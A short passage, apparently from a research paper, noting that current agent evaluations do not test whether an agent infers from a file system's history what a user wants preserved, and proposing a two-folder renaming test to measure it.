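None of these evaluations measures whether an agent can infer from the existing state what someone wants to keep. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios come closest, since their agents can discover unstated requirements by looking around, but they don't test whether an agent considers how that state came about. A test could give an agent two folders with equally odd file names, one named by hand over several years and the other named automatically by a scanner. If asked to tidy up, an agent that took this history into account would rename the scanner's files freely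 but check before changing the others.
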